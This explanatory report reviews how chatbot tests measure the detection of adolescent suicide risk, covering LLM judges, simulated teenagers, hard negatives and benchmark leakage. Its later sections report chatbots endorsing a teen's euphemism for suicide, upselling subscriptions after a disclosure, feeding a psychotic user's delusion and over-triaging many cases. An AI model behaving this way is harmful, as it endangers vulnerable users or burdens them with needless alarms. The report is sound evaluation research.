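A detector that made exactly the same mistakes as the clinicians would score 100%, well above a detector that made no mistakes. This could happen if a developer trained the detector on labels from the same clinicians who later supplied the reference standard.

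Having several clinicians label each conversation makes the labels much more accurate if the clinicians' errors are independent. A majority vote of three clinicians as accurate as those in the example would have a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 99.3%, which would raise the perfect detector's apparent sensitivity from 67% to 94%. Voting does not correct the error if all three misread the same slang in the same way.

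Testers can also check how much their results depend on whose labels they use. Lyu and colleagues recalculated their results using the second clinician's labels instead of the agreed ones. The language model's answers were the same, but the rate at which it failed to demand a needed crisis resource fell from 15.4% (2 of 13 cases) to 5.6% (1 of 18). With so few cases, changing a few labels can cut the measured failure rate by almost two-thirds.

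### Language models as judges

Clinicians cannot read tens of thousands of conversations each time a company updates a chatbot, so many testers use an LLM judge, a language model that scores the replies. In VERA-MH, the judge reads a conversation and answers up to 35 multiple-choice questions, most of them yes or no. For each aspect of the chatbot's behavior, the questions run from the most serious failure to the least. The first failure determines the rating, and only a chatbot with no failures is rated "best practice." Belli and colleagues found that these narrow questions made both clinicians and models more consistent. The answers also show which failure led to a poor rating.

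Bentley and colleagues compared ratings from four judges, including GPT-4o, with the clinicians' majority ratings. Alpha was 0.81 (0.75 to 0.87) for GPT-4o and ranged from 0.77 to 0.82 across the four judges. The judges were less good at finding the worst replies. The clinician majority gave 106 ratings of high potential for harm, and each judge matched between 82 and 90 of them, a sensitivity of 77% to 85%.

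*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher figure from a larger test, which also covers self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse. Six clinicians rated 151 transcripts of simulated conversations, with at least three rating each one. A GPT-4o judge exactly matched the clinicians' consensus in 94.2% of 6,751 comparisons on individual rubric items.

That percentage is not corrected for chance, and some items were very easy to agree on. On the clinical judgment items, pairs of clinicians agreed 98.2% of the time and the judge matched the consensus every time, perhaps because nearly all the replies deserved the same rating. On the severity of suicide risk, rated on four levels, the judge matched the consensus 77.5% of the time. Vowels and colleagues also calibrated the judge on the same 151 transcripts, so its agreement on new ones could be lower.

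Two K-Bench clinicians agreed with each other on 89.4% of items, less often than the judge agreed with the consensus. A consensus is easier to match than an individual, so this doesn't show that the judge was better than a clinician. If three clinicians are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions and make independent errors, any two of them would agree 82% of the time, but a judge that is also right 90% of the time would match their majority 88% of the time. A fairer comparison treats the judge as one more rater. When Bentley and colleagues did this with the GPT-4o judge, alpha was 0.76, compared with 0.77 among the clinicians alone, so the judge was about as consistent with the clinicians as they were with one another.

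A judge can also be consistent and wrong. Lyu and colleagues used Llama 3.3 to judge whether chatbot replies lacked a required crisis resource. Its verdicts were identical in three runs, but it wrongly flagged 55 of 65 replies that already contained one. When they asked the same model only whether a resource was present, it detected one in 54 of those 55. The model could evidently find the resource but did not apply the rule correctly, and repeating the runs would not have revealed the error.

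### Judging adolescents' conversations

Neither VERA-MH nor K-Bench shows how well a judge interprets what teenagers write. The VERA-MH profiles include nobody under 18, and Vowels and colleagues do not report the ages of their simulated patients. High agreement on adult material suggests that a judge can apply a written rule much as clinicians do, but it does not show that the judge would recognize a crisis signal in a teenager's joke, slang or practical question. A judge that missed such a signal would make its error before applying any rule about the chatbot's reply.

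The closest evidence on adolescents comes from *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test with simulated users aged 13 to 17. Ten clinicians reviewed 30 of its conversations, with three clinicians assigned to each. They decided which of 22 safety criteria applied and whether the chatbot had met them. The AI model used as a judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, matched the clinician majority on 91% of 612 decisions, but alpha was only 0.63, because most criteria did not apply to most conversations and so were easy to agree on. A second AI judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, matched the majority on 89%, with an alpha of 0.52.

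The 91% figure excludes the hardest decisions, another 46 cases in which all three clinicians chose different answers and there was no majority to match. Alpha among the clinicians was 0.55, well below the VERA-MH figure, though the two tests used different criteria. Only 58 of the decisions concerned the quality of a reply to which both the judge and the majority thought a criterion applied. Alpha for those was 0.66, which is encouraging but is based on few cases.

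A judge may also share the blind spots of the chatbot it scores. If a model does not recognize a euphemism for suicide in conversation, it may also overlook the euphemism as a judge and record no miss. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was itself one of the chatbots in SAFE-Teen, and in K-Bench GPT-4o played both the patient and the judge. However, a judge sees the whole conversation and answers a direct question about risk, so it could catch something it would have missed as a chatbot.

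The VERA-MH study offers limited evidence on whether a model scores its own replies more leniently. GPT-4o's scores matched the clinicians' most closely on its own replies (alpha 0.92), which might suggest that it did not favor them. But the clinicians also agreed with one another most closely on those replies, so they may have been easier to rate. Bentley and colleagues consider the evidence mixed and suggest pooling several judges. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), a set of 610 mental health conversations, uses a panel of three judges from different companies.

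Pooling several models' judgments reduces errors peculiar to one model, but models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. Lyu and colleagues cite a study by Li and colleagues in which LLM judges overrated replies and missed many safety concerns that mental health professionals had noticed. The only direct check is to have people who know how teenagers write label a sample of teenagers' conversations, and then measure how often the judge misses a crisis signal that the chatbot also missed.

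### The case against expert consensus

All of these comparisons use clinicians' judgments as the standard, but there are good reasons to doubt those judgments. Clinicians predict later suicide attempts better than chance but poorly, according to research that Vowels and colleagues cite. Psychiatrists can also disagree about diagnoses. In field trials of the current edition of the DSM, kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the disorder.

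Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, found even lower agreement about chatbots. Three psychiatrists rated 360 replies to invented messages on eight factors. The intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement for numerical ratings, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below a common minimum of 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm and least about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

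Some psychiatrists were consistently stricter than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, they attributed their ratings to different priorities, such as safety, keeping the person engaged, or cultural context. Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging such ratings produces a compromise that matches no clinician's view. Because the psychiatrists differed consistently, the errors in a majority vote are probably not independent, so adding clinicians would help less than in the calculation above.

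Agreement was much higher in the VERA-MH study, probably in large part because the raters were trained, used a detailed rubric and came from a single company. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that a shared workplace culture may have inflated agreement. This agreement shows that clinicians can learn to apply the same rules, but the rules could still be wrong.

Clinicians' labels also leave out young people's own views. The clinicians who wrote the SAFE-Teen scenarios had treated adolescents, and the criteria drew partly on earlier research with adolescents, but no adolescent checked whether the simulated teenagers sounded real. Teenagers might know better than a psychiatrist whether a phrase is a common joke, or whether a question would make them close the chat. They can't replace clinicians, though, because a phrase that is common among friends can still be worth asking about.

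The best defense of expert consensus is that clinicians only have to decide whether what someone wrote is a reason to ask more questions, which is easier than predicting what that person will do. A doctor can reasonably ask about chest pain without knowing which patients will have a heart attack. In the trials that the US Preventive Services Task Force reviewed, asking about suicide caused no additional short-term distress. The K-Bench clinicians also agreed more often on items about identifying suicide risk (81.7%) than on items about its severity (65.7%), although the two figures are not strictly comparable because the items had different answer options.

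This defense is fairly convincing for a gentle question but much weaker for an alert to a parent. Clinicians do not always agree even about when to ask. Those in the SAFE-Teen study found it hard to decide how to balance checking for risk against introducing worries unnecessarily.

When clinicians disagree about whether a conversation showed a crisis, testers can record how many thought it did instead of keeping only the majority's answer. Suppose three clinicians label a test set, and all three label 200 conversations as crises, while only two of the three label another 100 that way. One chatbot misses 10 of the unanimous cases and 50 of the contested ones, while another misses 40 and 20. Both miss 20% of the crises identified by majority vote, but the second misses four times as many of the unanimous cases.

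## Choosing the test conversations

Two testers can measure very different sensitivities for the same chatbot, even with labels from the same clinicians, if one of them chooses easier conversations. Researchers who evaluate medical tests call this the spectrum effect, in which a test's measured accuracy changes with the mix of easy and hard cases.

### The spectrum effect

Most conditions range from clearly absent to clearly present, and a test makes most of its errors near the boundary. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) illustrates this with a pregnancy test. The test looks excellent in an antenatal clinic, where nearly everyone is either definitely pregnant or a friend or relative who very probably isn't. It does worse in the wider community, where some women are at a very early stage of pregnancy.

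They also imagine a test for bacterial infection. Its sensitivity and specificity are both 97% when researchers compare infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with orthopedic patients. In the general population, its sensitivity is 72% and its specificity is 92%.

Case-control studies, like the first comparison, recruit known cases and healthy people separately. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, their patients tend to be "the sickest of the sick" and their controls the "healthiest of the healthy". It cites Lijmer and colleagues, who reviewed 184 studies and found that this design overstated performance about threefold (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5).

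The threefold figure refers to the diagnostic odds ratio, the odds of a positive result in a true case divided by the odds in a non-case. A test with a true sensitivity and specificity of 80% has a diagnostic odds ratio of 16. Tripling that gives 48, the ratio for a test with a sensitivity and specificity of 87%.

The difference can be larger for a particular test. *Diagnostic accuracy of serological tests for the diagnosis of Chikungunya virus infection* reports that one type of antibody test had a pooled sensitivity of 93.1% in case-control studies and 83.2% in studies with other designs. Its specificity was 99.3% in the case-control studies and 96.1% in the others, so the false-alarm rate was more than five times as high in the others.

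A tester who compares "i want to kill myself" with requests for pasta recipes is running the chatbot equivalent of a case-control study.

### How the mix changes a score

Suppose detector A flags 97% of conversations with explicit statements of suicidal thoughts but only 60% of those with indirect ones. Detector B flags 90% and 75%. (These numbers are invented.)

| Share of crisis conversations that are explicit | Sensitivity of A | Sensitivity of B |
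|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97.0% | 90.0% |
| 80% | 89.6% | 87.0% |
| 50% | 78.5% | 82.5% |
| 20% | 67.4% | 78.0% |
| 0% | 60.0% | 75.0% |

The mix can move detector A's sensitivity anywhere between 60% and 97%, and it also determines which detector looks better. A looks better if more than about 68% of the crisis conversations are explicit, and B does otherwise.

To choose between them, a developer would need to know how openly teenagers write to chatbots about suicide. The evaluations published so far don't show this, so the right mix is unknown. Testers should therefore report the two rates separately, so that anyone who later learns the real mix can calculate the overall sensitivity.

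### Errors by severity in 112 vignettes

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of non-cases matters. The study covered 28 combinations of a psychiatric problem and a type of risk, such as depression with self-neglect. For each combination, a language model wrote four vignettes, one at each level of urgency. Another model turned each vignette into a message from the patient or someone close to them, and 15 chatbots assessed how soon the patient needed care.

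| Correct level | Chatbots chose it | Chose a more urgent level | Chose a less urgent level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine care | 46% | 54% | – |
| Assessment within a week | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| Assessment within 24 to 48 hours | 52% | 48% | 0% |
| Immediate assessment | 94% | – | 6% |

Of the 786 errors, 763 were too cautious. In the other 23, all among the 415 emergencies, a chatbot recommended assessment within 24 to 48 hours. In many of these cases, the chatbot recognized a severe deterioration but justified waiting because there was no active suicidal intent or current violence. The chatbots reported high confidence in all 23 cases, so asking how confident they were would not have helped identify these errors.

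If a tester used these results to measure how often chatbots wrongly declare an emergency, the false-alarm rate would depend on which cases counted as non-emergencies. With the 24-to-48-hour cases, it would be 48% (a specificity of 52%). With the routine and one-week cases, it would be at most 5% (a specificity of at least 95%), because only about 40 of the errors were off by two levels or more.

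Some of the errors at the middle levels may be reasonable judgments, since the 50 clinicians who rated the vignettes agreed least at those levels. But the chatbots were still least accurate on the one-week cases when Weilnhammer and colleagues scored them against clear clinician consensus. Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to overstate urgency more. The chatbots ranked the vignettes in a similar order and differed mainly in their thresholds between levels.

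These results are weak evidence of how chatbots would do with teenagers. The messages had a median length of 564 words and contained every fact needed for the decision, whereas a teenager might type six words and wait for a reply. The models are also older than today's best.

### Four sources of test conversations

| Source | Main strength | Main weakness for adolescents |
|---|---|---|
| Single scripted prompts | Cheap, and identical for every chatbot | Leave out risk that emerges over several messages |
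| Scripted multi-turn conversations | Can spread signs of risk over many messages | The "teenager" cannot react to the chatbot's replies |
| Model-simulated users | React to replies, and can produce thousands of conversations | May not write or disclose as teenagers do |
| Real conversations | Contain teenagers' own words | Hard to collect ethically and to label |

Most published tests use single prompts, which are good for checking whether changing one word alters the reply, since everything else stays fixed. But one multi-turn study that Zuromski and colleagues reviewed found that unsafe content increased as conversations went on, which single prompts could not have shown.

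Scripted conversations let a tester reveal risk gradually and give every chatbot the same messages. But the script can stop making sense once the chatbot responds. If the chatbot asks "are you safe right now?" and the next scripted line is about a math test, the teenager appears to be dodging the question. A chatbot that asks good questions would face more of these odd exchanges than one that asks none.

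Human role-players can answer such questions, but Belli and colleagues rejected them for VERA-MH because they considered role-play expensive, slow to repeat and ethically questionable. In tests about adolescents, the role-players would also usually be adults, who would have to guess how a 14-year-old writes.

### VERA-MH's simulated users

The language model that plays the user in VERA-MH now has 100 personas, of whom 30 are at high risk of suicide, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and 10 at no risk. Belli and colleagues randomly assigned other characteristics, such as age, social isolation and how openly the person discloses suicidal thoughts. They left out race and withheld the personas' names from the model to discourage stereotypes. They recommend two conversations per persona, each with up to 30 turns, and estimate that evaluating one provider costs about $220.

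Early simulated users were unconvincing. They wrote several grammatical paragraphs at a time, sometimes described their state of mind between asterisks, and thanked the chatbot profusely. The developers then told the model simulating the users to match the persona's tone and to leave if the chatbot was no longer useful. Many simulated users now end the conversation in apparent frustration.

Clinicians have given mixed ratings of these users' realism. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) reports that clinicians found the users in a small early set of conversations highly realistic. In the later validation study, Bentley and colleagues asked clinicians to rate realism from 1 to 5. The median rating was 4 for how the user came across as someone with mental health concerns, but 3 for how the user communicated. The average rating for communication ranged from 2.5 when Claude Opus 4.1 played the user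 to 3.2 when Gemini 3 did. Clinicians complained mainly about repetition, and the developers have since given simulated users a memory of what they have already said.

The disclosure styles are a bigger problem for measuring the spectrum effect. Simulated users often disclosed more or less than their personas specified. In about half of the mismatches the user was too open, and in the other half too guarded, so telling every simulated user to be more reserved would not fix the problem. A tester who compared "low disclosure" with "high disclosure" users would be comparing two mixed groups, which could make the chatbot's weakness with indirect disclosure look smaller than it is.

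Belli and colleagues also warn against relying on the realism ratings, because it is unclear what the clinicians should compare the conversations with. Clinicians may know therapy transcripts best, and people are usually more direct with chatbots than with therapists. The validation study has no realism ratings for simulated adolescents.

### How K-Bench was built

Vowels and colleagues built K-Bench from anonymized accounts by people who had experienced suicidal thoughts, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse. They expanded the accounts into a scheme of 122 variables, including past trauma, protective factors and willingness to disclose. The scheme combines all 16 possible sets of the four risks, from none to all four, with three levels of how coherently the person thinks. It produced 14,400 candidate vignettes.

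The benchmark uses 200 vignettes, 160 with at least one active risk and 40 with none. The simulated patient talks for up to 20 turns and reveals any risk gradually. Twenty turns is sometimes too few, because a chatbot may start asking about one risk, hear about another, and reach the limit before it can discuss safety or treatment.

Vowels and colleagues checked how realistic the simulated patients were by comparing their words with those of real users in 50 spoken conversations with Amanda, a mental health chatbot. They split both sets into pieces of about 20 words and used software to measure how similar the pieces were in meaning. The two sets overlapped substantially.

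This is useful evidence about ordinary conversations but not about crises. The studies that supplied the real conversations had excluded users at risk, so Vowels and colleagues could compare only their no-risk patients. Pieces of 20 words are also too short to show whether a disclosure unfolds plausibly over a whole conversation.

The evaluation covered 125 configurations of 33 models from 14 providers. Each configuration combined a model with particular instructions and reasoning settings. The average score for clinical judgment, which includes recognizing risk, was 99.8 out of 100. The average for exploring the risk, for example by asking how immediate it was, was 79.9, with scores ranging from 22.1 to 93.1. Claude Fable 5 had the highest combined score on the two, at 96.1. The average overall score was almost the same for imminent risk (96.4) as for low risk (96.8).

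Instructions to act as a warm source of emotional support raised the combined score in 24 of 61 comparisons and lowered it in 37. More reasoning raised it in 9 of 30 and lowered it in 21. The average changes were small, but the scores of some configurations changed by several points, and one weak model gained 18 points from the supportive instructions. A model's score without added instructions may therefore be a poor predictor of how a product that adds its own will perform.

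### Hard negatives

A hard negative is a conversation that resembles a crisis but contains no crisis signal. Without hard negatives, a detector that reacts to any mention of death or sadness can get a nearly perfect score. The table pairs four types with matching crisis signals. (These examples are invented.)

| Type | Hard negative | Matching crisis signal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sadness | "she dumped me, been crying all day" | "she dumped me, don't see the point of being here" |
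| Slang | "that quiz killed me, im dead" | "that quiz killed me, wish i was dead for real" |
| Homework | "need 3 risk factors for suicide for health class" | "need 3 risk factors for suicide for health class, pretty sure i have them all" |
| A grieving friend | "my friend's dad died, what do i say to her" | "my friend's dad died and she says she wants to be with him" |

The spectrum effect applies to these conversations too. A detector that flags 1% of chats about recipes and football but 25% of hard negatives has a specificity of 99% if tested only on the first kind and 75% if tested only on the second. ChatGPT gave needless crisis resources in replies about ADHD, which shows that false alarms can be common even when nobody mentions death.

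Many published tests, including DistressBench and the OLMo-2 study, could not detect this problem because they contain no non-cases. No one seems to have made a full count of such tests.

Other tests include non-cases, but too few to measure a false-alarm rate well. VERA-MH's 10 no-risk personas produce 20 conversations in a standard run. If a chatbot raised no false alarms in those 20, its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 17%. If it raised none on K-Bench's 40 no-risk vignettes, the rate could still be as high as 9%.

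Scoring rules can also hide false alarms. VERA-MH rates a needless flag as "suboptimal", which lowers the chatbot's rating. But K-Bench skips its questions on judgment and exploration for any risk the patient doesn't have, so a chatbot that wrongly treated a no-risk patient as suicidal would lose no points on the combined risk score, though it might lose some elsewhere.

### Running each conversation more than once

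Because replies vary, one good reply doesn't show that a chatbot handles a case reliably. If it misses a particular crisis signal 10% of the time, a single run has a 90% chance of showing no problem. Three runs have a 27% chance of revealing at least one miss, and 29 runs have a 95% chance.

How much a test needs repeating depends on the task. When Weilnhammer and colleagues sent the same message three times, the chatbots gave almost the same urgency level each time (intraclass correlation 0.97). But the researchers had asked for one of four labels, at a setting that makes a model's output fairly predictable. A long conversation probably varies more, because a small difference in an early reply changes what a simulated user says next.

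Repeated runs cannot replace more cases. The 415 emergency trials in the triage study came from only 28 emergency vignettes, each given to 15 chatbots. If the trials had been independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 5.5% miss rate would have been about 3.7% to 8.2%. Weilnhammer and colleagues accounted for the repetition and got a wider interval of 1.8% to 15.9%. Once a few runs have shown how much the replies vary, a tester with a fixed budget should usually write more conversations rather than repeat the existing ones.

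### Saturation and leakage

A benchmark is saturated when nearly every new model gets close to the maximum score. Zuromski and colleagues report that existing benchmarks in this field are already saturated, and K-Bench's average of 99.8 for clinical judgment suggests that this part of K-Bench is too. Such a score could mean that current models recognize almost every crisis, or that the test makes crises too easy to recognize. New conversations with more indirect signals would help show which explanation is right.

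Leakage occurs when test material reaches a model's training data or a developer tunes a model to the test. The chatbot may then respond well to the published prompts but poorly to paraphrases of them. VERA-MH reduces this risk by generating new conversations for every run, but its personas are public and fixed, so a developer could still train for them. A company could also run the test several times and publish only the best result.

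Vowels and colleagues instead publish K-Bench's methods and scores but withhold the patient prompts, the rules for when patients disclose, and the transcripts. This makes it harder to train a chatbot for the test, but outsiders can't judge whether the patients sound real. The secrecy is also incomplete, because a developer's servers normally receive the patient's side of every conversation during testing.

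A tester can check for leakage by writing new conversations to the same specification and comparing scores. If a chatbot detects 95% of the crisis signals in the old conversations and 80% in equally difficult new ones, the higher figure probably reflects familiarity with the test.

### Collecting conversations from minors

Real conversations would show how teenagers disclose distress to chatbots, but collecting them can harm the teenagers. Researchers usually need a parent's permission as well as the teenager's agreement, and asking the parent could reveal that the teenager has been confiding in a chatbot. Teenagers who agree to share their conversations may also be less secretive than those who refuse, so the sample could contain too many explicit disclosures.

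Removing names from transcripts gives limited protection, because details such as a quarrel at school or a family illness can identify someone. The transcripts may also describe friends who never agreed to take part. Researchers who read about a current crisis need a plan for responding to it, including who will contact the teenager and when a parent must be told.

Simulated conversations avoid these problems, which is probably one reason they are so common. The VERA-MH validation study didn't count as human subjects research because every user was artificial. But researchers have analyzed 20,000 real conversations with AI about mental health, and the study that recorded what high-risk adolescents typed on their phones shows that minors' private text can be studied with consent.

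Less intrusive methods could also make tests more realistic. Teenagers could rewrite invented conversations in their own words without disclosing anything about themselves, or donate ordinary chats about homework and breakups to serve as hard negatives. A chatbot company could also run an outside tester's detector on its own servers and release only the counts, although someone would still have to read a sample of the conversations to find any the detector missed.

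## What tests with simulated teenagers have found

In a persona test, a researcher or a program plays a teenager and someone scores the chatbot's replies. In most of these tests, chatbots reacted when the teenager mentioned suicide outright but often missed indirect signs of risk. This pattern appears in models from both 2024 and 2026. None of the tests gives a sensitivity that would apply to real teenagers, partly because the definition of success differed from test to test.

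### Chatbots from 2024 and 2025

Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, covered the most products. They held 75 conversations, three with each of 25 popular chatbots. Clark (2025), in *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, asked ten chatbots to endorse bad ideas, such as dropping out of school. Sobowale, Humphrey and Zhao (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Psychotherapy Chatbots Used by Youth*, rated five chatbots that many young people use as therapists. Researchers at Common Sense Media, an advocacy group, worked with psychiatrists at Stanford's Brainstorm lab to test four leading assistants for *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025).

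| Test | Chatbots and dates | Simulated users | Who scored the replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sobowale and colleagues | Replika, Snapchat's My AI, and characters on PolyBuzz, Character.AI and CHAI, August to October 2024 | A high school student with social anxiety and a college student with depression | Three trained raters, who also played the users |
| Brewster and colleagues | 15 companion chatbots and 10 general assistants, by mid-2025 | Three cases: suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and substance use | Two pediatricians who did not know which chatbot had replied |
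| Clark | Ten assistants, companions and therapy bots, before August 2025 | Three teenagers aged 14 to 16 | The researcher who played them |
| Common Sense Media | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4, autumn 2025 | Teenagers with signs of 13 mental health conditions | Researchers and psychiatrists |

Chatbots usually reacted when simulated teenagers were explicit about a crisis. All ten chatbots that Clark tested responded at once to open talk of suicide or violence. The four assistants in the Common Sense Media test generally offered a helpline, expressed concern and urged the teenager to tell an adult.

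The chatbots did not always respond helpfully. Sobowale and colleagues found that Replika and the CHAI character suggested a paid subscription after the user disclosed suicidal thoughts. Most of the five chatbots rarely gave a crisis contact unless the rater asked for one. My AI always recognized that a user needed more support, but it also offered mental health resources for mild symptoms, which the raters found off-putting.

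Overall, the five chatbots were rated good on 31 of 80 items about monitoring and risk, or 39%. This figure combines four different items from each of 20 evaluations, so it is not a sensitivity. The chatbots did fairly well on recommending human help for suicidal thoughts and poorly on the other items.

One of Clark's three fictional teenagers was a girl who wanted to join her AI friends "in eternity", a euphemism for suicide. Three of the ten chatbots supported the idea, including both companion chatbots. With so few chatbots, the 95% confidence interval for that 30% runs from about 11% to 60%. Nine endorsed her plan to stay in her room for a month without speaking to any human, although she had told them she was depressed and had stopped her medication and therapy.

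During the tests, Clark praised the chatbots for their support and pressed them to take a clear position, so these rates may be higher than a less insistent teenager would see. Clark also reports 19 endorsements out of 60, but the breakdowns by chatbot and by idea both add up to 20, a minor discrepancy that a second rater might have caught.

Common Sense Media found that the four assistants did much worse in long conversations than in short ones. In one, a tester described symptoms of psychosis over several messages and then mentioned a tool that could predict the future. Gemini's teenage version responded enthusiastically and asked how the tool worked. Claude was better than the others at connecting scattered signs, and it kept expressing concern when the tester played the signs down. The assessment's excerpts show that such failures happen but not how often.

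Companion chatbots, designed for friendship or role play, did far worse than general assistants. Brewster and colleagues judged that general assistants recognized the need for more care in 27 of 30 conversations (90%), and companions in 18 of 45 (40%). General assistants referred the teenager to a specific resource in 22 conversations (73%), and companions in 5 (11%). The confidence intervals for recognition, about 74% to 97% and 27% to 55%, do not overlap. These intervals are somewhat too narrow because each chatbot contributed three conversations, but the gap is probably too large to be due to chance.

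Only a third of those conversations were about suicidal thoughts. Ratings were similar across the three cases, so the gap probably applies to suicide too, but the study was too small to measure that gap well on its own. Nine of the 15 companions set a minimum age of 18. Their makers might object that no teenager should be using them, but the four chatbots with that limit in Clark's test readily continued with users who gave a much younger age.

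### Indirect risk in newer models

Newer models still miss indirect signs of suicide risk. For their SAFE-Teen test, Mock and colleagues ran 32,555 simulated conversations with 18 models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios, and the researchers expanded them into 983 versions. The simulated teenager disclosed everything in some versions and hinted, denied the problem or turned down help in others.

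Each version ran with and without an added "teen-aware" prompt, which stated that the user was between 13 and 17 and instructed the model to put safety first, discourage emotional dependence and direct anyone in immediate danger to crisis support. The prompt reduced the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%. Failures to discourage emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%.

The prompt had no measurable effect on how the models handled indirect suicide risk. When a teenager showed risk factors without mentioning suicide, the models failed to respond to the risk in 52% of cases, with or without the prompt. After a teenager disclosed recent self-harm, they failed to check for injury and suicidal intent about 75% of the time, again with little difference between conditions. Instructing a model to stop a behavior seems easier than instructing it to notice something.

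These rates overstate how often a single conversation goes wrong, because a model was counted as failing a scenario if it failed any version of it. If a model had a 10% chance of failing each of nine versions, and the failures were independent, it would fail 61% of scenarios. Real failures probably cluster, which would make the overstatement smaller. Mock and colleagues also compared individual conversations in which the model had offered outside help. Without the prompt, the failure rate across all criteria was 19.9% when the teenager accepted the help and 23.7% when they declined it, about half the headline rate of 43.3%.

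On the criteria for acute harm, which include suicide, self-harm, abuse and psychosis, failure rates with the prompt ranged from 10.5% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 48.5% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. The judge was another Claude model, so the exact ranking deserves some caution. None of the 22 criteria penalizes a needless question about suicide, so the scores provide little information about false alarms.

Nine of the models save the reasoning they produce before replying, which gives some evidence, separate from the reply, of what they recognized. Another model checked this reasoning for details that clinicians had marked as important. In the opening turn, the reasoning treated such a detail as a safety concern 69% of the time, mentioned it without connecting it to any risk 30% of the time, and left it out 1% of the time.

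The models often failed to interpret what they had read even in an opening turn, when there were no earlier messages to lose track of. This is evidence against Common Sense Media's suggestion that chatbots miss patterns because they process each message somewhat independently.

Recognizing a risk also did not ensure an adequate reply. Replies failed in 66% of cases when the model did not recognize the risk in its reasoning, 58% when it recognized the risk but did not plan every required step, and 14% when it planned every step. In a few cases, the model recognized a risk but decided to skip or delay a step, almost always because the teenager had refused help. These percentages are approximate because saved reasoning may omit part of what influenced a reply.

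Mock and colleagues tested the models directly rather than through the apps that teenagers use, so their results don't include the effects of any separate classifier, banner or parental alert in those apps.

### Estimating how many teenagers a failure reaches

A failure rate doesn't show how many teenagers get a bad reply, because some chatbots have many more users than others. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and built a small one about American adolescents to show how a tester could account for these differences in use.

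Yu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 scenarios with direct and indirect disclosures, role play and longer conversations. A language model rated each reply on five therapeutic skills, such as building trust and responding to what the person needs. They then combined the ratings with estimates of how many teenagers use each chatbot for mental health advice, how often, and how common and severe each problem is.

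For suicide attempts that caused injury, 12.5% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies were rated below "Good", the same share as for Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 9.7% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. But the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol as for Claude Sonnet 5, mainly because Yu and colleagues put ChatGPT's share of use at 59% and Claude's at 3%. A small improvement in a popular chatbot could therefore help more teenagers than a large improvement in one that few of them use.

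The estimates are rough, and Yu and colleagues present them as an illustration rather than a count of harmed teenagers. Their figure of 14,000 relevant interactions a month for Gemini also looks inconsistent, because Gemini's stated 10% share would give about 7,800 if calculated the same way as ChatGPT's figure.

The benchmark is also weak evidence about detection, because it rates therapeutic skill. The judge agreed with an expert on 77% of 30 sampled items, with a confidence interval of about 59% to 88%. Most disagreements arose when the expert inferred an unstated meaning, so the judge was least reliable on the kind of message that chatbots most often miss.

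### A comparison with real patients

*Comparing ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro in Adolescent Psychiatric Emergencies* (Oztermeli, Yıldırım Budak and Görmez, 2026) used the consultation notes of 36 real adolescents who had come to an emergency department in February and March 2024 with suicidal thoughts or after a suicide attempt. The researchers entered structured information from the notes into the two models and compared the models' recommendations with the clinicians' decisions.

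Clinicians chose to hospitalize 33.3% of the patients, while ChatGPT recommended it for 58.3% and Gemini for 36.1%. ChatGPT agreed with the clinicians on hospitalization in only 41.6% of cases. If these percentages all describe the same yes-or-no decision, ChatGPT recommended hospitalization for 6 of the 12 patients whom clinicians hospitalized and for 15 of the 24 whom they did not. Recommending hospitalization for a random 58.3% of patients would have matched the clinicians about 47% of the time.

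Oztermeli and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT was more consistent with clinicians than Gemini was, and that such models show promise as decision support. The hospitalization figures give little reason for optimism, but both models are now old, 36 patients is a small sample, and clinicians' decisions to hospitalize are not always right.

The study avoids the main weakness of persona tests because it used real patients rather than imagined ones. But it doesn't test whether a chatbot can notice that someone is suicidal. Every patient had already come to the hospital because of suicidal thoughts or behavior, and a clinician had already asked the questions and written down the answers. A chatbot that did well here could still miss a teenager who hints at suicide while asking for help with homework.

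### ChatGPT for Teens: the written replies

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of instructions, classifiers and settings that ChatGPT applies to accounts it estimates belong to users aged 13 to 17. The Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT before the announcement, from July 13 to August 17, and again after it, from August 25 to September 28. The main comparison used accounts registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent's account.

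The results below cover the 201 prompts, out of 390, that psychiatrists had marked in advance as warranting a crisis resource. (The 95% confidence intervals in parentheses follow from the published percentages and the number of prompts.)

| What the reply included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Any resource | 77% (71–82%) | 74% (68–80%) |
| A crisis hotline | 33% (27–40%) | 23% (18–29%) |
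| A specific kind of professional | 68% (61–74%) | 58% (51–65%) |
| A general medical resource | 46% (39–53%) | 37% (31–44%) |
| Advice to involve a trusted adult | 87% (82–91%) | 94% (90–97%) |

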